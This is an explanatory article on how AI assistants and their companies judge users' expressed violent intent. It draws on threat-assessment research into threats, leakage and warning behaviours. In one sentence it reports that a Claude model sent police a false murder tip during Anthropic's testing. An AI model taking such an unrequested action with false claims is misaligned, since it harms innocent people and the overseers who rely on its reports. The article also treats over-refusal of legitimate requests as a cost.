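# Expressed harmful intent, real risk and when an AI assistant should refuse

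## What does an assistant have to decide when a user voices harmful intent?

Some users of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude say that they want to hurt someone, or give a harmful reason for a request. Such a statement, open or implied, is *expressed intent*. The assistant has to respond within seconds, usually with no other information about the person. It must decide whether to help, which may aid someone planning an attack, or refuse, which may turn away someone who was angry, joking or writing a novel. Mother Jones (2026) reported that only a few attacks had followed the use of a chatbot to plan violence by April 2026, but specialists in assessing threats told the magazine that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing.

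The problem can take different forms, as in these three invented examples. One user types "I could kill my boss" and asks for nothing. Another writes, "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? I want to stab my housemate." A third asks which poisons an autopsy would miss and gives no reason.

An assistant has to distinguish what the user says, what the user intends, what the user is able to do, and what the answer would add. It can directly observe only what the user says. "I could kill my boss" is usually a figure of speech, and even the sentence about the housemate could come from a person in a rage, a teenager testing the software, or somebody who means it. In *Threat Assessment*, a guide written for American police, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) observed that people make threats for many reasons, only some of which involve the intention or capacity to act. They added that a person can pose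 a grave danger without ever making a threat. The lack of a stated reason in the poison question therefore doesn't show whether the person who asked it is dangerous.

Ability is separate from intent. An employee may mean every word of a threat against his boss but live a thousand miles away, with no weapon and no plan. The user with the knife could act much more easily, because the knife is in the kitchen and the housemate, if real, lives in the same home.

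What an answer would add is usually called its *uplift*, meaning how much it raises the chance or scale of harm compared with what the user could do without it. Advice on sharpening a knife gives an attacker almost no uplift, since anyone can find it in a minute and a blunt knife also wounds. Answering the poison question could give more, depending on what the answer contains. A general account of how toxicologists work adds little, but a named substance and a dose could solve a problem that a would-be poisoner cannot easily solve alone.

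The knife message has the most alarming wording of the three and the poison question the least, but answering the poison question would give the most uplift. An assistant that considered only stated intent would therefore refuse the knife advice and name the poison, while one that considered only uplift would explain knife sharpening to a person who has just said they plan to stab someone. Neither rule looks adequate, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how far the user's words should change a judgement that would otherwise depend on uplift.

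An assistant can also err by refusing. *Over-refusal* means declining a request that the assistant should have answered, as when a crime novelist asks how detectives investigate a poisoning and the assistant lectures them instead of answering.

### What the model can do and what the company can do

The possible responses range from an ordinary answer to a call to the police. The model, the trained system that writes the replies, handles some of them, and the company that runs it handles the others.

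| Response | Who acts | What a mistake costs a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Model | Nothing |
| Answer in part, leaving out the dangerous detail | Model | Some missing information |
| Decline | Model | The help they came for, unless they find it elsewhere |
| Talk about the stated intent | Model | A minute, perhaps some embarrassment |
| End the chat | Model or other software, under the company's rules | The conversation |
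| Ban the account | Company | Access to the service, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Refer the user to the police | Company | A police inquiry, possibly a criminal charge |

The model can combine several of these in one reply. For example, it might withhold the sharpening advice and ask what has happened with the housemate. With the boss message, the model has nothing to decline, so it chooses between treating the remark as a figure of speech and asking about it.

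According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants them to discuss violence with people who ask for factual, historical or preventive reasons, but without operational detail. Automated systems flag worrying accounts and conversations, and trained staff review the flagged material in context. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. The last possible step is a *referral*, in which the company reports the user to the police or another authority.

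Ending a chat is only partly the assistant's decision. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to close a conversation automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). If this happens repeatedly, the company may then temporarily pause the account. The software closes the chat in the moment, but it follows a policy that people wrote beforehand, and the pause depends on a pattern that no single chat would reveal.

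Evidence that justifies one of these responses may fall far short of justifying another, partly because some mistakes do more harm than others. A joker who is refused sharpening advice loses the time it takes to search for it. A referral to the police can do much more harm. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Bans fall between the two because a company can reverse them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 of the bans, which shows that a large number of bans are mistaken. Those figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't give an error rate for violence, and many people with a good case may never have appealed.

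The responses also call for different kinds of judgement. A model can decline the poison question because the answer is too dangerous to give to everyone who might send those words, without believing anything bad about the person who sent it. A ban for violent intent or a referral requires a judgement about one particular person, which evidence about the answer cannot support. The knife message gives good reason to worry about the user but hardly any reason to think the advice itself is dangerous, so talking about the housemate may matter more than whether the model explains how to use the whetstone.

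Companies therefore limit which conversations they refer to the police. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It gives user data to a government without legal process only if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a similar proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which would reserve referral, after human review, for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Providers would choose their own response to content that is worrying but not clearly illegal.

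People can also be harmed when a high bar for police referral screens out a real threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada about eight months before the attack but had not referred her to the police. According to Constantin, the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not break down these referrals or say how many users it banned or chats it ended. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the people it bans for violence it also reports.

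There is a practical case for leaving referral decisions to a human reviewer. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police during testing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Claude model sent the police a false tip about a murder during Anthropic's own testing. A human reviewer can make mistakes too, but has a chance to stop a report like that before it reaches the police.

### Four terms for judging a warning sign

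The same four terms describe how well a signal picks out dangerous people, whether the signal is a sentence, a classifier's score or a reviewer's hunch. To make the terms concrete, suppose that 100,000 users type something violent in a month and that ten of them go on to attack someone. These numbers are invented.

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is in the group being judged, before anyone considers a signal. Here it is one in 10,000. The rate depends on the group, and would presumably be far lower among all users of the assistant, including those who only want recipes.

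*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous people whom a test flags. A filter that flags eight of the ten attackers has a sensitivity of 80%.

*Specificity* is the share of harmless people the test does not flag. If the filter flags 1 of every 100 harmless users, its specificity is 99%.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are dangerous. This filter flags eight attackers and about 1,000 harmless users, so its positive predictive value is below 1%.

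People often mistake sensitivity, the share of attackers a filter catches, for positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are attackers. The mistake is large when attackers are rare. In the example, the filter catches 80% of attackers, but more than 99 in 100 of the people it flags are not attackers. Such a flag might justify a follow-up question from the model, which would barely inconvenience a harmless user. Sending the police to all of the thousand or so people flagged would be very hard to defend.

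### What threat assessment can lend, and where the comparison breaks

*Threat assessment* means identifying people who may be planning violence, judging how dangerous they are, and managing the danger to prevent an attack. It deals with *targeted violence*, which is planned violence against a person, group or place chosen in advance, and includes assassinations, school shootings and many workplace attacks. The US Secret Service developed the approach from its work protecting the president. The field's basic model came from a study of the most serious assassination cases, which the agency began in 1992. *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), by the agency's National Threat Assessment Center, now offers the same model to state and local police.

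Threat assessment is relevant to chatbots because its practitioners have spent decades deciding what alarming statements mean. Unlike the designers of an AI assistant, they have long been able to compare what people said with what they later did. The National Threat Assessment Center finds that people who pose a risk do not always make direct threats beforehand, though they often tell those around them what they intend. It also finds no demographic profile of an attacker, which is a reason not to let a model infer danger from a user's apparent age, sex or background. *Threat Assessment in College Settings* notes that many people who do make threats turn out to pose no danger once an assessor understands the circumstances.

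Threat assessors study planned attacks, so their findings are more useful for assessing a user who asks about undetectable poisons with murder in mind than one in a fight with a housemate, which may start and end within an hour.

The main limit of the comparison is that an assessor has more ways to understand the circumstances than an assistant does. Fein and colleagues say an assessor should consult interviews with the person, journals and letters, relatives, coworkers, landlords, earlier victims, and the records of police, courts and mental health services. The Secret Service guide pairs an initial interview with corroborative ones. An assessor given the knife message could find out whether there is a housemate, whether the two have fought, and whether police have been to the address before. The assessor could also return a week later to see whether the person was moving toward an attack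 or away from one, which Fein and colleagues treat as a separate stage of the evaluation.

A model has only the text. It can ask about the housemate, but the answer comes from the same user, who has a reason to say he was joking if he wants the advice. A long conversation helps somewhat, since it may show a pattern that no single message would. The company may have more information, such as earlier chats from the same account, but its reviewers also work only from text and don't visit anyone.

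Text does have one advantage, as the New York University proposal stresses: a chatbot may receive private signs of planning before the person has threatened anyone in public and before the police know of any risk. Threat assessors mostly begin with a report from someone who was already worried. A referral passes what the user typed to people who can investigate in person, but it also exposes the user to whatever may follow from that investigation.

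## How do people who make threats differ from people who pose them?

A person makes a threat by saying they will do harm. A person poses a threat by being on course to do harm, which shows in their actions, whether or not they say anything. Fein and colleagues wrote that some people who make threats end up posing them, many never do, and some people who pose a threat never make one. They also warned that investigators who wait for a threat may miss better evidence, such as signs that someone is choosing a target.

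Their guide opens with the case of John Salvi. In April 1993, a few weeks after an anti-abortion activist murdered a doctor in Florida, a young man at a protest in Brookline, Massachusetts, told the protest's leader that the killer was a hero. She thought he was unstable and told a police officer the same day. On December 30, 1994, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at two Brookline clinics. Prosecutors charged Salvi, whom she remembered as the man at the protest. By her account, he had praised a murder but had not said he would hurt anyone. But she gave that account to the Boston Globe after the shootings, when it was much easier to see an angry remark as a warning.

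### What attackers had said beforehand

The main evidence on attackers comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, a study of assassination cases that the Secret Service began in 1992. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) reports its results. The project covered all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996, or to have approached one in order to attack. They were involved in 74 incidents, of which 25 targeted the president and 14 targeted film, sports or media celebrities. Sixteen people acted in groups and the rest alone. The researchers gathered court, police, mental health and social services records on all 83 and interviewed 24 of them.

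Forty-three of the 83 had carried out an attack, and none of the 43 had directly threatened the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had directly threatened either the target or the police. Yet two-thirds had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack. They told relatives, friends and coworkers, or wrote about it in journals. Threat assessors call it *leakage* when someone tells a third party that they intend to harm a target.

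*Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, a 2011 review by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy, gives more detailed figures from the same project. Only 23% of the 83 people had communicated with the target, but 77% had spoken or written about the target to someone else. Although 63% had at some time made a direct, indirect or conditional threat about the target, hardly any had made one to the target. That is unsurprising, since a person planning an ambush has an obvious reason not to warn the target and much less reason to keep quiet with a friend.

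A study of 24 people who attacked Western European politicians, which Meloy also reviews, likewise found that none had directly threatened the victim first.

Both studies started with attackers and looked backwards, so they can show how many attackers had made threats, but not how many people who make threats go on to attack. They may also miss dangerous people whose threats got them stopped. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a quick response to a threatening message may have prevented or deterred many people from acting. About six of the 83 people they studied had directly threatened the target or the police, and all of them were among the 40 who never completed an attack. This is consistent with police intervening because of the threats, but people who threaten openly may also be less determined to attack.

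### Whether people who send threats turn up

Very few people who threaten an official ever attack one. *Threats, Approach Behavior, and Violent Recidivism* (Eke, Meloy and colleagues, 2014) cites 1,370 reports of threats or disturbing messages to justice officials that the US Marshals handled in 2012, and a separate count of only 133 completed or attempted attacks on such officials between 1950 and 2012. A 1999 article by the psychologist Randy Borum, with Fein and colleagues, reports the same pattern in Secret Service files, where very few of the thousands of people who had threatened a protected official ever tried to harm one. Such cases are still increasing, with the Capitol Police opening 14,938 cases about concerning statements and behavior in 2025, up from 9,474 the year before (Axios, *Threats against members of Congress skyrocketed in 2025*, 2026).

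Attacks are so rare that researchers who study threatening letters usually count *approaches* instead, which are unwanted attempts to get physically close to the target. Nearly every attack requires an approach.

*Threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters to members of the United States Congress* (1991), by Park Dietz and colleagues, compared 43 letter writers who sought a face-to-face encounter with a member of Congress with 43 who did not. Twenty of the 86 had threatened assassination. Those who made threats were significantly less likely to seek an encounter, whatever kind of threat they made and whatever harm they threatened. Because the researchers chose equal numbers for the two groups, the comparison can show which features of a letter are associated with seeking an encounter, but not how likely any given writer is to seek one. In a 1989 report on the same research, Dietz and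 Martell put the true rate of such approaches nearer 12%.

A larger study by Mario Scalora and colleagues, *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* (2002), covered 4,387 case files and also found that people who approached a member of Congress were less likely to have used threatening language. James, Farnham and colleagues (2022) give the numbers behind that result in *Threats to public figures and association with approach*. Of the cases, 986 (22.5%) involved an approach. About 32% of all cases involved a threat, but only 21.5% of the people who approached had made one. Those figures imply that roughly 15% of people who made threats approached, compared with 26% of everyone else.

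A 15% chance of an unwanted visit is still substantial. Meloy complains that some threat assessors read "less likely" in the early findings as "never" and came to believe that people who make direct threats are not dangerous.

Approach is also an imperfect measure of violence. Approachers in the Scalora study were more likely than the others to have asked for help, and a desperate constituent who arrived at an office counted the same as a man with a knife. Threats were less common among people who approached, but 42% of the approaches that involved a weapon or an attempted or actual assault had come with a threat, a higher share than among all cases.

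Studies of other targets give mixed results, as the review by James and colleagues shows.

| Target | Cases | How likely threateners were to approach, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood celebrities, letters | 214 | No clear difference |
| Celebrities, stalking and harassment files | 271 | More likely |
| Congress, letters | 86 | Less likely |
| Congress, all case files | 4,387 | Less likely |
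| Congress, recent case files | 316 | Less likely |
| Congress, written contacts | 326 | No clear difference |
| British royal family | 222 | Less likely, though not among people who tried to breach security |
| Dutch royal family | 107 | Less likely |

The studies defined threats differently. Some counted only threats of physical harm, while others included vague threats to a politician's reputation. James and colleagues thought that mixing cases with different motives was a bigger problem. They followed 126 threat assessment cases forward in time and grouped them by motive. Particular types of threat were associated with the person later approaching the target in cases driven by a grievance, but not in cases where the person wanted a relationship with the target. The association disappeared when the researchers pooled all the cases, as earlier studies had done.

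Pooling different groups of people can even reverse a real association between making threats and turning up in person. Suppose 100 people write to a politician for help. None makes a threat, and 40 turn up at the office. Another 100 write with a grievance. Half of them make threats, and ten of those 50 turn up, compared with five of the 50 who make no threat. Among people with a grievance, a threat doubles the chance of turning up, from 10% to 20%. But when the two groups are pooled, 20% of those who made threats turned up, against 30% of those who did not. A researcher with only the pooled figures would conclude that people who make threats are less likely to turn up.

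### Student threats

Schools face the same problem, usually with people who know each other. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, divided student threats into two kinds. A *transient* threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intent to harm, and an explanation or apology can settle it. A *substantive* threat involves intent that lasts beyond the moment. A detailed plan, an attempt to get a weapon or repetition of the threat over time suggests that it is substantive. Staff who cannot tell which kind a threat is should treat it as substantive.

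"I'm going to kill you" could belong to either kind. Assessors decide which by talking to the student and to witnesses, so the classification depends on much more than the words.

In a field test that Cornell and colleagues published in 2004, teams in 35 Virginia schools assessed 188 threats and resolved about 70% as transient. Principals later reported that no student had carried out the threatened violence. A statewide study in 2018 covered 1,865 cases from 785 schools. Few students attempted what they had threatened, but the odds of an attempt were about 12 times as high when the team had judged the threat serious. Because there were so few attempts, the plausible range for that estimate runs from five to 30. The schools also acted on the threats they heard about, especially the serious ones, so nobody knows how many students would have gone ahead if they had done nothing.

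### Where threats do come before violence

*Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) reported a much more worrying result. The study followed 613 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria of threatening to kill someone in 1993 or 1994. Within ten years, 44% had a further conviction for a violent offence. Nineteen people (3%) had committed a homicide, and another eight had been convicted of attempted murder. The researchers put the homicide rate at more than 100 times what chance would predict. They cite an older study of 100 psychiatric patients who had made threats to kill, three of whom committed a homicide within five years.

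The person threatened was often not the later victim. In 14% of cases, the offender committed another offence against that person, most often an assault. Offenders killed five of the people they had originally threatened, so at least 14 of the 19 killers killed somebody else.

These figures don't show how much the threat itself adds to the risk, because Warren and colleagues had no comparison group of similar offenders who had made no threat. For 60% of the sample, the threat was a fairly minor part of the crimes that had brought them to court, and people with such records often offend again. Where the threat was the only or main offence and the court had not imposed prison, about a third were later convicted of violence, which is lower than among the rest but still high.

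The Canadian study by Eke and colleagues did include such a comparison. All 86 of its subjects had harassed police officers, judges, lawyers or other justice officials in Ontario. Forty-seven had made threats, and the other 39 had sent disturbing or intimidating messages that contained no threat. Over a follow-up of about two years, 26% of those who had made threats committed a new violent offence, compared with 8% of the others. None of the violence was against the official they had targeted. It consisted mainly of domestic assaults, fights with other men and attacks on fellow inmates.

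Plausibly, people who threaten a judge are often violent in general but much less often plan to attack the judge. The people who had made threats were also more likely to have juvenile criminal records and problems with alcohol or drugs. The sample is small, with only 15 violent reoffenders, so the true difference between the groups could be much smaller or larger.

### Relationship, target and sample

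Much of the apparent conflict comes from who was threatening whom. In the Victorian cases where the records showed the relationship, 38% of the threats were to partners or relatives, 36% to acquaintances or coworkers, 6% to strangers and 0.2% (one case) to public figures. The Victorian study and the studies of letters to Congress therefore describe almost entirely different situations.

*Violence in stalking situations* (2009), by Troy McEwan and colleagues, shows how much the relationship between stalker and victim matters, even within one kind of offence. The researchers examined 211 stalkers referred to a mental health service. Among stalkers whose former partners had rejected them, making threats was one of the three best predictors of violence, along with previous violence and having a job. For all other stalkers, threats were not among the best predictors, which were being under 30,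 using drugs or alcohol at the time, and previous violence.

For practical reasons, a threat to a former partner should be more serious than a threat to a senator. Someone who threatens a former partner usually knows where the partner lives and works, may share children with them and may have hit them before. A person who threatens a senator typically has no such access and would have to get past security. The grievance against a former partner is also likely to keep coming up, for example at every custody hearing.

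How a study selects its cases also affects its findings. Surveys in several countries suggest that 1.5% to 2% of people receive a frightening threat in a given year, and that about 30% of them tell the police. The study by Warren and colleagues included a case only if the threat had frightened the victim, as the Victorian offence requires, the police had laid a charge, and a court had convicted. Each of those steps probably removed more empty threats than serious ones. The Capitol Police, by contrast, open a file on almost anything that worries a congressional office.

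An even more selective sample produces a higher figure. *No Idle Threat* (2019) examined 236 psychiatric patients in Australia whose threats appeared in incident reports, and found that 55% of the threats led to violence, within 24 hours in 64% of those cases. The paper describes most violent threats in general as harmless expressions of emotion. Hospital staff are presumably more likely to report a patient who hits someone than one who only shouts, which would raise the percentage. The patients were also often close to the people they threatened.

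Finally, the studies counted different outcomes. The research on letters recorded whether the writer approached a particular target, while the Victorian research counted any violent conviction over ten years, whoever the victim was. Someone who threatens a politician, never goes near them and is later convicted of beating up a neighbor would count as harmless in the research on letters and dangerous in the Victorian research.

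### What changes when the listener is a chatbot

A chatbot is usually told about a threat and is not its target, so it is more like the friends and relatives in the Exceptional Case Study Project than a politician opening a letter. Attackers rarely threaten their targets, but many of the same attackers had told someone else, so the rarity of direct threats is a poor reason to dismiss what a user types. Eke and colleagues found that other people knew of the threat in 62% of the cases that involved one. Those who knew included a wife, a psychiatrist and other inmates, and some offenders had written about it in journals or online forums. Talking to an assistant is in some ways like confiding in a person and in some ways like writing in a journal.

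People often threaten someone to frighten them or to get something from them, and a message that only a chatbot reads can do neither. An empty threat in such a message could still have other explanations, such as anger, joking, fiction or curiosity about how the software will react.

None of this evidence shows how often users who voice a threat go on to act. The Secret Service researchers counted attackers who had confided in someone, but nobody counted the far larger number of people who say something violent to a friend and then do nothing. Psychotherapists are perhaps the closest human comparison, since patients tell them about threats to other people. Under a 1985 California law, therapists whose patients make a serious threat can limit their liability by trying to warn the victim and notifying the police. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*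 reports that the San Francisco police received only 337 such notifications in five years. Staff had already judged these threats serious after meeting the patients, so even a full record of what those patients did next would reveal little about unfiltered chats.

For the same reason, the 44% from Victoria cannot be applied to chatbot users. No frightened victim, police officer or court has screened their statements. Typing to a chatbot also takes very little effort, which may matter. In a comparison Meloy describes of letters and emails to members of Congress, about half of each contained threatening language, but letter writers were more likely to approach the members.

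The relationship between the user and the intended victim is probably the most useful factor for an AI assistant to take from this research. A user who writes about killing the president resembles the people in the Secret Service's files, very few of whom ever attempted an attack. A user who writes about killing a former girlfriend resembles the group of stalkers whose threats did predict violence, particularly if he has hurt her before. The invented user who wants to stab his housemate is closer to the second case, because he lives with the intended victim and could act that night. The conversation or a follow-up question can often reveal who the intended victim is, although the assistant cannot check the answer.

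An AI assistant should not assume that the person named in a threat is the only one in danger. Most of the killers in the Victorian study killed someone other than the person they had threatened, and the Canadian offenders who threatened judges and police officers went on to assault partners, other men and fellow inmates.

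## Which behaviours come before planned violence, and which could a chatbot see?

Many people who say violent things never attack anyone, so threat assessors pay closer attention to what a person does than to what they say. Their standard model is the *pathway to violence*, which the threat management specialists Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston described in a 2003 book. *Threat Assessment Glossary* (Bulling and Scalora, 2013) defines its six steps. A hypothetical warehouse worker whose manager has just fired him can illustrate them.

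The *grievance* is a highly personal sense of having been wronged, often with a wish for revenge or a feeling of mission. The worker believes his manager made up the complaint that got him fired. *Ideation* begins when he starts to see violence as an acceptable and useful answer. In *research and planning*, he gathers information about the target and ways to attack, for example by finding out where the manager now works. *Preparation* includes getting a weapon, arranging transport, rehearsing, and final acts such as making a will. A *breach* means getting past the target's security. The last step is the *attack* or an attempt at one.

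Grievance and ideation happen largely in the person's head, and many people with a grievance never become violent. Buying a weapon or getting past a guard takes effort and carries some risk of arrest, so people are less likely to do it idly.

### Eight warning behaviours

Meloy and colleagues sorted the signs that assessors look for into eight *warning behaviours*, which are changes in conduct that may indicate rising risk. The definitions below paraphrase *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern*, by Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, and the invented examples continue the story of the warehouse worker.

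- *Pathway*: any research, planning, preparation or action that forms part of an attack. He notes what time the manager leaves work.
- *Fixation*: an increasingly unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause. He talks about nothing but the manager, and his friends stop calling.
- *Identification*: seeing oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause, or identifying with earlier attackers. He makes a workplace killer's face his profile picture.
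- *Novel aggression*: a first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, which may test whether the person can do it. He has never been in a fight, but he punches a stranger.
- *Energy burst*: more frequent or more varied activity connected with the target, even if each act is harmless. He used to write to the company once a month and now writes daily.
- *Leakage*: telling a third party of an intent to harm the target. He tells a cousin that the manager won't live to see Christmas.
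- *Last resort*: growing desperation, with a belief that only violence is left and that it must come soon. He tells his sister he has tried everything and is out of time.
- *Directly communicated threat*: a threat to the target or the police. He emails the manager to say he will kill him.

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist that combines these eight behaviours with ten longer-standing characteristics. Meloy developed it to assess people who might commit terrorist attacks alone. The ten characteristics include moral outrage over a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, dependence on an online community, failure at work, mental disorder and a history of criminal violence.

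An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown, beginning with the warning behaviours. Allely and Wicks explain in *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)* that the checklist has no cut-off score and that assessors should not judge risk by counting items. A single warning behaviour calls for active management, which may include interviewing the person and their family, checking records and making a safety plan. A person who has a cluster of the longer-standing characteristics but no warning behaviour needs only monitoring and regular review.

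An AI company could not apply that rule as it stands to its users. Leakage is a warning behaviour, so everyone who told a chatbot that they meant to hurt a particular person might qualify for active management. The checklist is meant for trained assessors working with people who have already worried somebody, and the rule makes more sense for their smaller caseload.

It is also uncertain how well the TRAP-18 predicts attacks. In Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, Meloy describes its predictive validity as promising. But Allely and Wicks searched for studies up to November 2021 and found 17, and in all of them the researchers applied the checklist to past events. Coders who know that a man became a terrorist may find warning signs more easily in his history. Meloy co-wrote ten of the 17 studies and earns income from the checklist.

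### What attackers had done beforehand

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) is the FBI's main study of the subject. It covers 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, mostly in places such as workplaces and schools. The researchers chose them from 160 incidents because the police files on them contained enough background, and excluded shootings that grew out of a sudden fight.

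The researchers could estimate planning time for 34 of the shooters, and 77% of those had planned for at least a week. Among the shooters whose preparation they could date, 46% had spent at least a week on it. The shooters showed an average of 4.7 kinds of behaviour that worried someone, most commonly signs of mental health problems (62%), trouble dealing with other people (57%) and leakage (56%). Other people usually noticed something the shooter said aloud. They noticed worrying behaviour online in only 16% of cases, though these shootings took place years before chatbots were widely used.

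The files showed only 14% of the shooters approaching or watching the target beforehand, and only 10% researching the site. Silver and colleagues suspect that most had no need to, since 73% had a known connection with the place. Also, 35% already had a gun that they did not appear to have acquired for the attack. A would-be attacker might therefore never ask a chatbot about a building or a weapon.

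The Secret Service found similar patterns in a study of 37 school attacks by 41 attackers. Meloy and O'Toole (2011) report in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* that in 81% of the attacks at least one other person knew the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack, and in 59% more than one person knew. In 93% of cases, the attacker's earlier behaviour had disturbed someone. Meloy and colleagues note that almost all the attackers had planned their attacks and that 78% had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts.

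Most studies find leakage in more than half of attackers. Meloy and O'Toole report it in 67% of 30 adult mass murderers. They also report that 58% of 34 adolescent mass murderers made threatening statements, usually to third parties. In the FBI sample, seven of the eight shooters under 18 had leaked their intent, compared with 51% of the adults. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some researchers counted only statements of intent while others included essays, drawings and any sign that another person knew. Some attackers leak nothing. Andrew Kehoe, whose bombs killed 45 people, most of them schoolchildren, in Bath, Michigan, in 1927, apparently told nobody.

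In 54% of the FBI's cases, at least one person who noticed worrying behaviour did nothing about it. In 83% someone spoke to the shooter directly, and in 41% someone reported some kind of worrying behaviour to the police, but Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander had reported leakage.

### The same signs in people who never attack

In 1966, Charles Whitman told a University of Texas psychiatrist that he had fantasized about going up the university's tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. Five months later, he killed 14 people in a shooting from the tower. The psychiatrist had not reported what Whitman said, and later explained that other students often made similar references to violence.

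Most research on warning signs cannot show whether he was right because, like the studies of assassins, it starts with attackers and does not measure how common the signs are among everyone else. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They compared the shooters they studied with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behaviour, and they warn readers not to treat the behaviours they list as predictive.

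A sign found in 80% of attackers can be nearly useless for predicting who will attack if it is about as common among people who never do. Suppose an employer has files on 1,010 resentful former employees, ten of whom later attack someone. Eight of the ten had complained bitterly about a manager, but so had 780 of the 1,000 who never hurt anybody. Of the 788 who complained, eight (about 1%) are attackers, roughly the same share as in the whole group.

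Now suppose that five of the ten attackers had followed the manager home, and so had five of the 1,000 others. Looking for this sign would miss half the attackers, but five of the ten people it picked out would be attackers. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common a sign is among dangerous people than among harmless ones. For complaining, it is 80% divided by 78%, or about 1.03. For following the manager home, it is 50% divided by 0.5%, or 100.

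Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a comparison group. Meloy and colleagues compared all nine school shooters they could identify in Germany between 1999 and 2010 with 31 other students who had alarmed people but whom the authorities judged to have no serious intention of attacking.

| Warning behaviour | School shooters (9) | Other students of concern (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 100% | 6% |
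| Identification | 100% | 10% |
| Fixation | 100% (of 8) | 16% |
| Last resort | 78% | 0% |
| Novel aggression | 56% | 3% |
| Energy burst | 22% | 0% |
| Leakage | 100% | 90% |
| Directly communicated threat | 11% | 39% |

Pathway behaviour was about 15 times as common among the shooters, while leakage was only 1.1 times as common. The way the researchers chose the students explains part of this. Most of the 31 had come to notice because of a threatening or worrying statement, so leakage and threats were almost certain to be common among them. The study suggests that among people who have already said something alarming, the statement itself doesn't help much to distinguish shooters from the others, though it doesn't show that leakage is uninformative about students in general. A company reviewing chats that its software has flagged for violent statements is also looking at a group selected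 in a similar way.

The other contrasts are probably too large. The researchers excluded any student whom police, psychiatrists or other experts had judged to pose even a mild risk, and those students are the hardest for an assessor to classify. The definition of pathway behaviour also includes carrying out the attack, so a coder is almost certain to find it in any completed attack.

Allely and Wicks reviewed two studies that compared groups of terrorists and found similar results. Böckler and colleagues compared people who had carried out attacks with people convicted of non-violent Islamist offences, such as spreading propaganda. The warning behaviours that separated the groups were pathway, last resort, energy burst and novel aggression. Meloy and another team also found more pathway, last resort and energy burst behaviour among attackers, along with more identification. Leakage did not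 separate the groups in either study.

The results are less clear when everyone in the comparison looks dangerous. Researchers matched 63 active shooters by age and gender with people whom a federal threat assessment team had considered high-risk. The people under assessment generally showed more worrying behaviour than the shooters, and their anger was more likely to have concerned somebody. The shooters were more likely to have suffered a humiliating event. These findings suggest that how much someone alarms other people is a poor way to rank cases that are already serious. However, some of the people under assessment might have attacked if nobody had intervened.

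Successful intervention can distort the evidence about pathway behaviour too. Meloy and the terrorism researcher Paul Gill compared terrorists who completed their attacks with those whose attacks failed or were stopped, and found that those who completed their attacks had shown less pathway behaviour. Police may find it easier to stop people whose preparations are visible, although Meloy and Gill caution that luck and tip-offs could also explain the difference.

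### What a chat can reveal

Most of these signs appear in a chat only if the user mentions them. Research is the main exception, because a user who asks the chatbot for help choosing a time or place is carrying out part of the plan in the chat. The ratings below follow from the definitions, not from measurements of real chats.

| Sign | In a chat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathway steps** | | |
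| Grievance | Likely visible | People readily describe how others have wronged them |
| Ideation | Likely visible | The user may say it outright, but so may a novelist |
| Research and planning | Partly visible | Questions may look ordinary, and the attacker may already know the place |
| Preparation | Partly visible | The user may ask for advice, but buys and rehearses elsewhere |
| Breach | Invisible | It happens at the target's home or building |
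| Attack | Invisible | The chat may simply stop |
| **Warning behaviours** | | |
| Pathway | Partly visible | As for research and preparation |
| Fixation | Likely visible | It shows in repeated chats about one person or cause, rarely in a single message |
| Identification | Likely visible | The user may admire past attackers or talk like a soldier |
| Novel aggression | Invisible | The chatbot learns of it only if the user confesses |
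| Energy burst | Partly visible | The company can count messages but not letters or visits |
| Leakage | Likely visible | The statement of intent is in the chat |
| Last resort | Partly visible | The user may write of despair or a deadline, but relatives may see more |
| Directly communicated threat | Partly visible | The user may draft it in the chat, but sends it elsewhere |

The signs easiest to see in a chat are mostly weak evidence. Grievances and violent thoughts are common among harmless people, and leakage separated the groups poorly in the comparison studies. Preparation would be much more informative, but most of it happens outside the chat. Fixation and identification are more promising, because both can show up in text and were far more common among the German shooters than among the other students. However, a company may need to look at weeks of conversation to recognise either.

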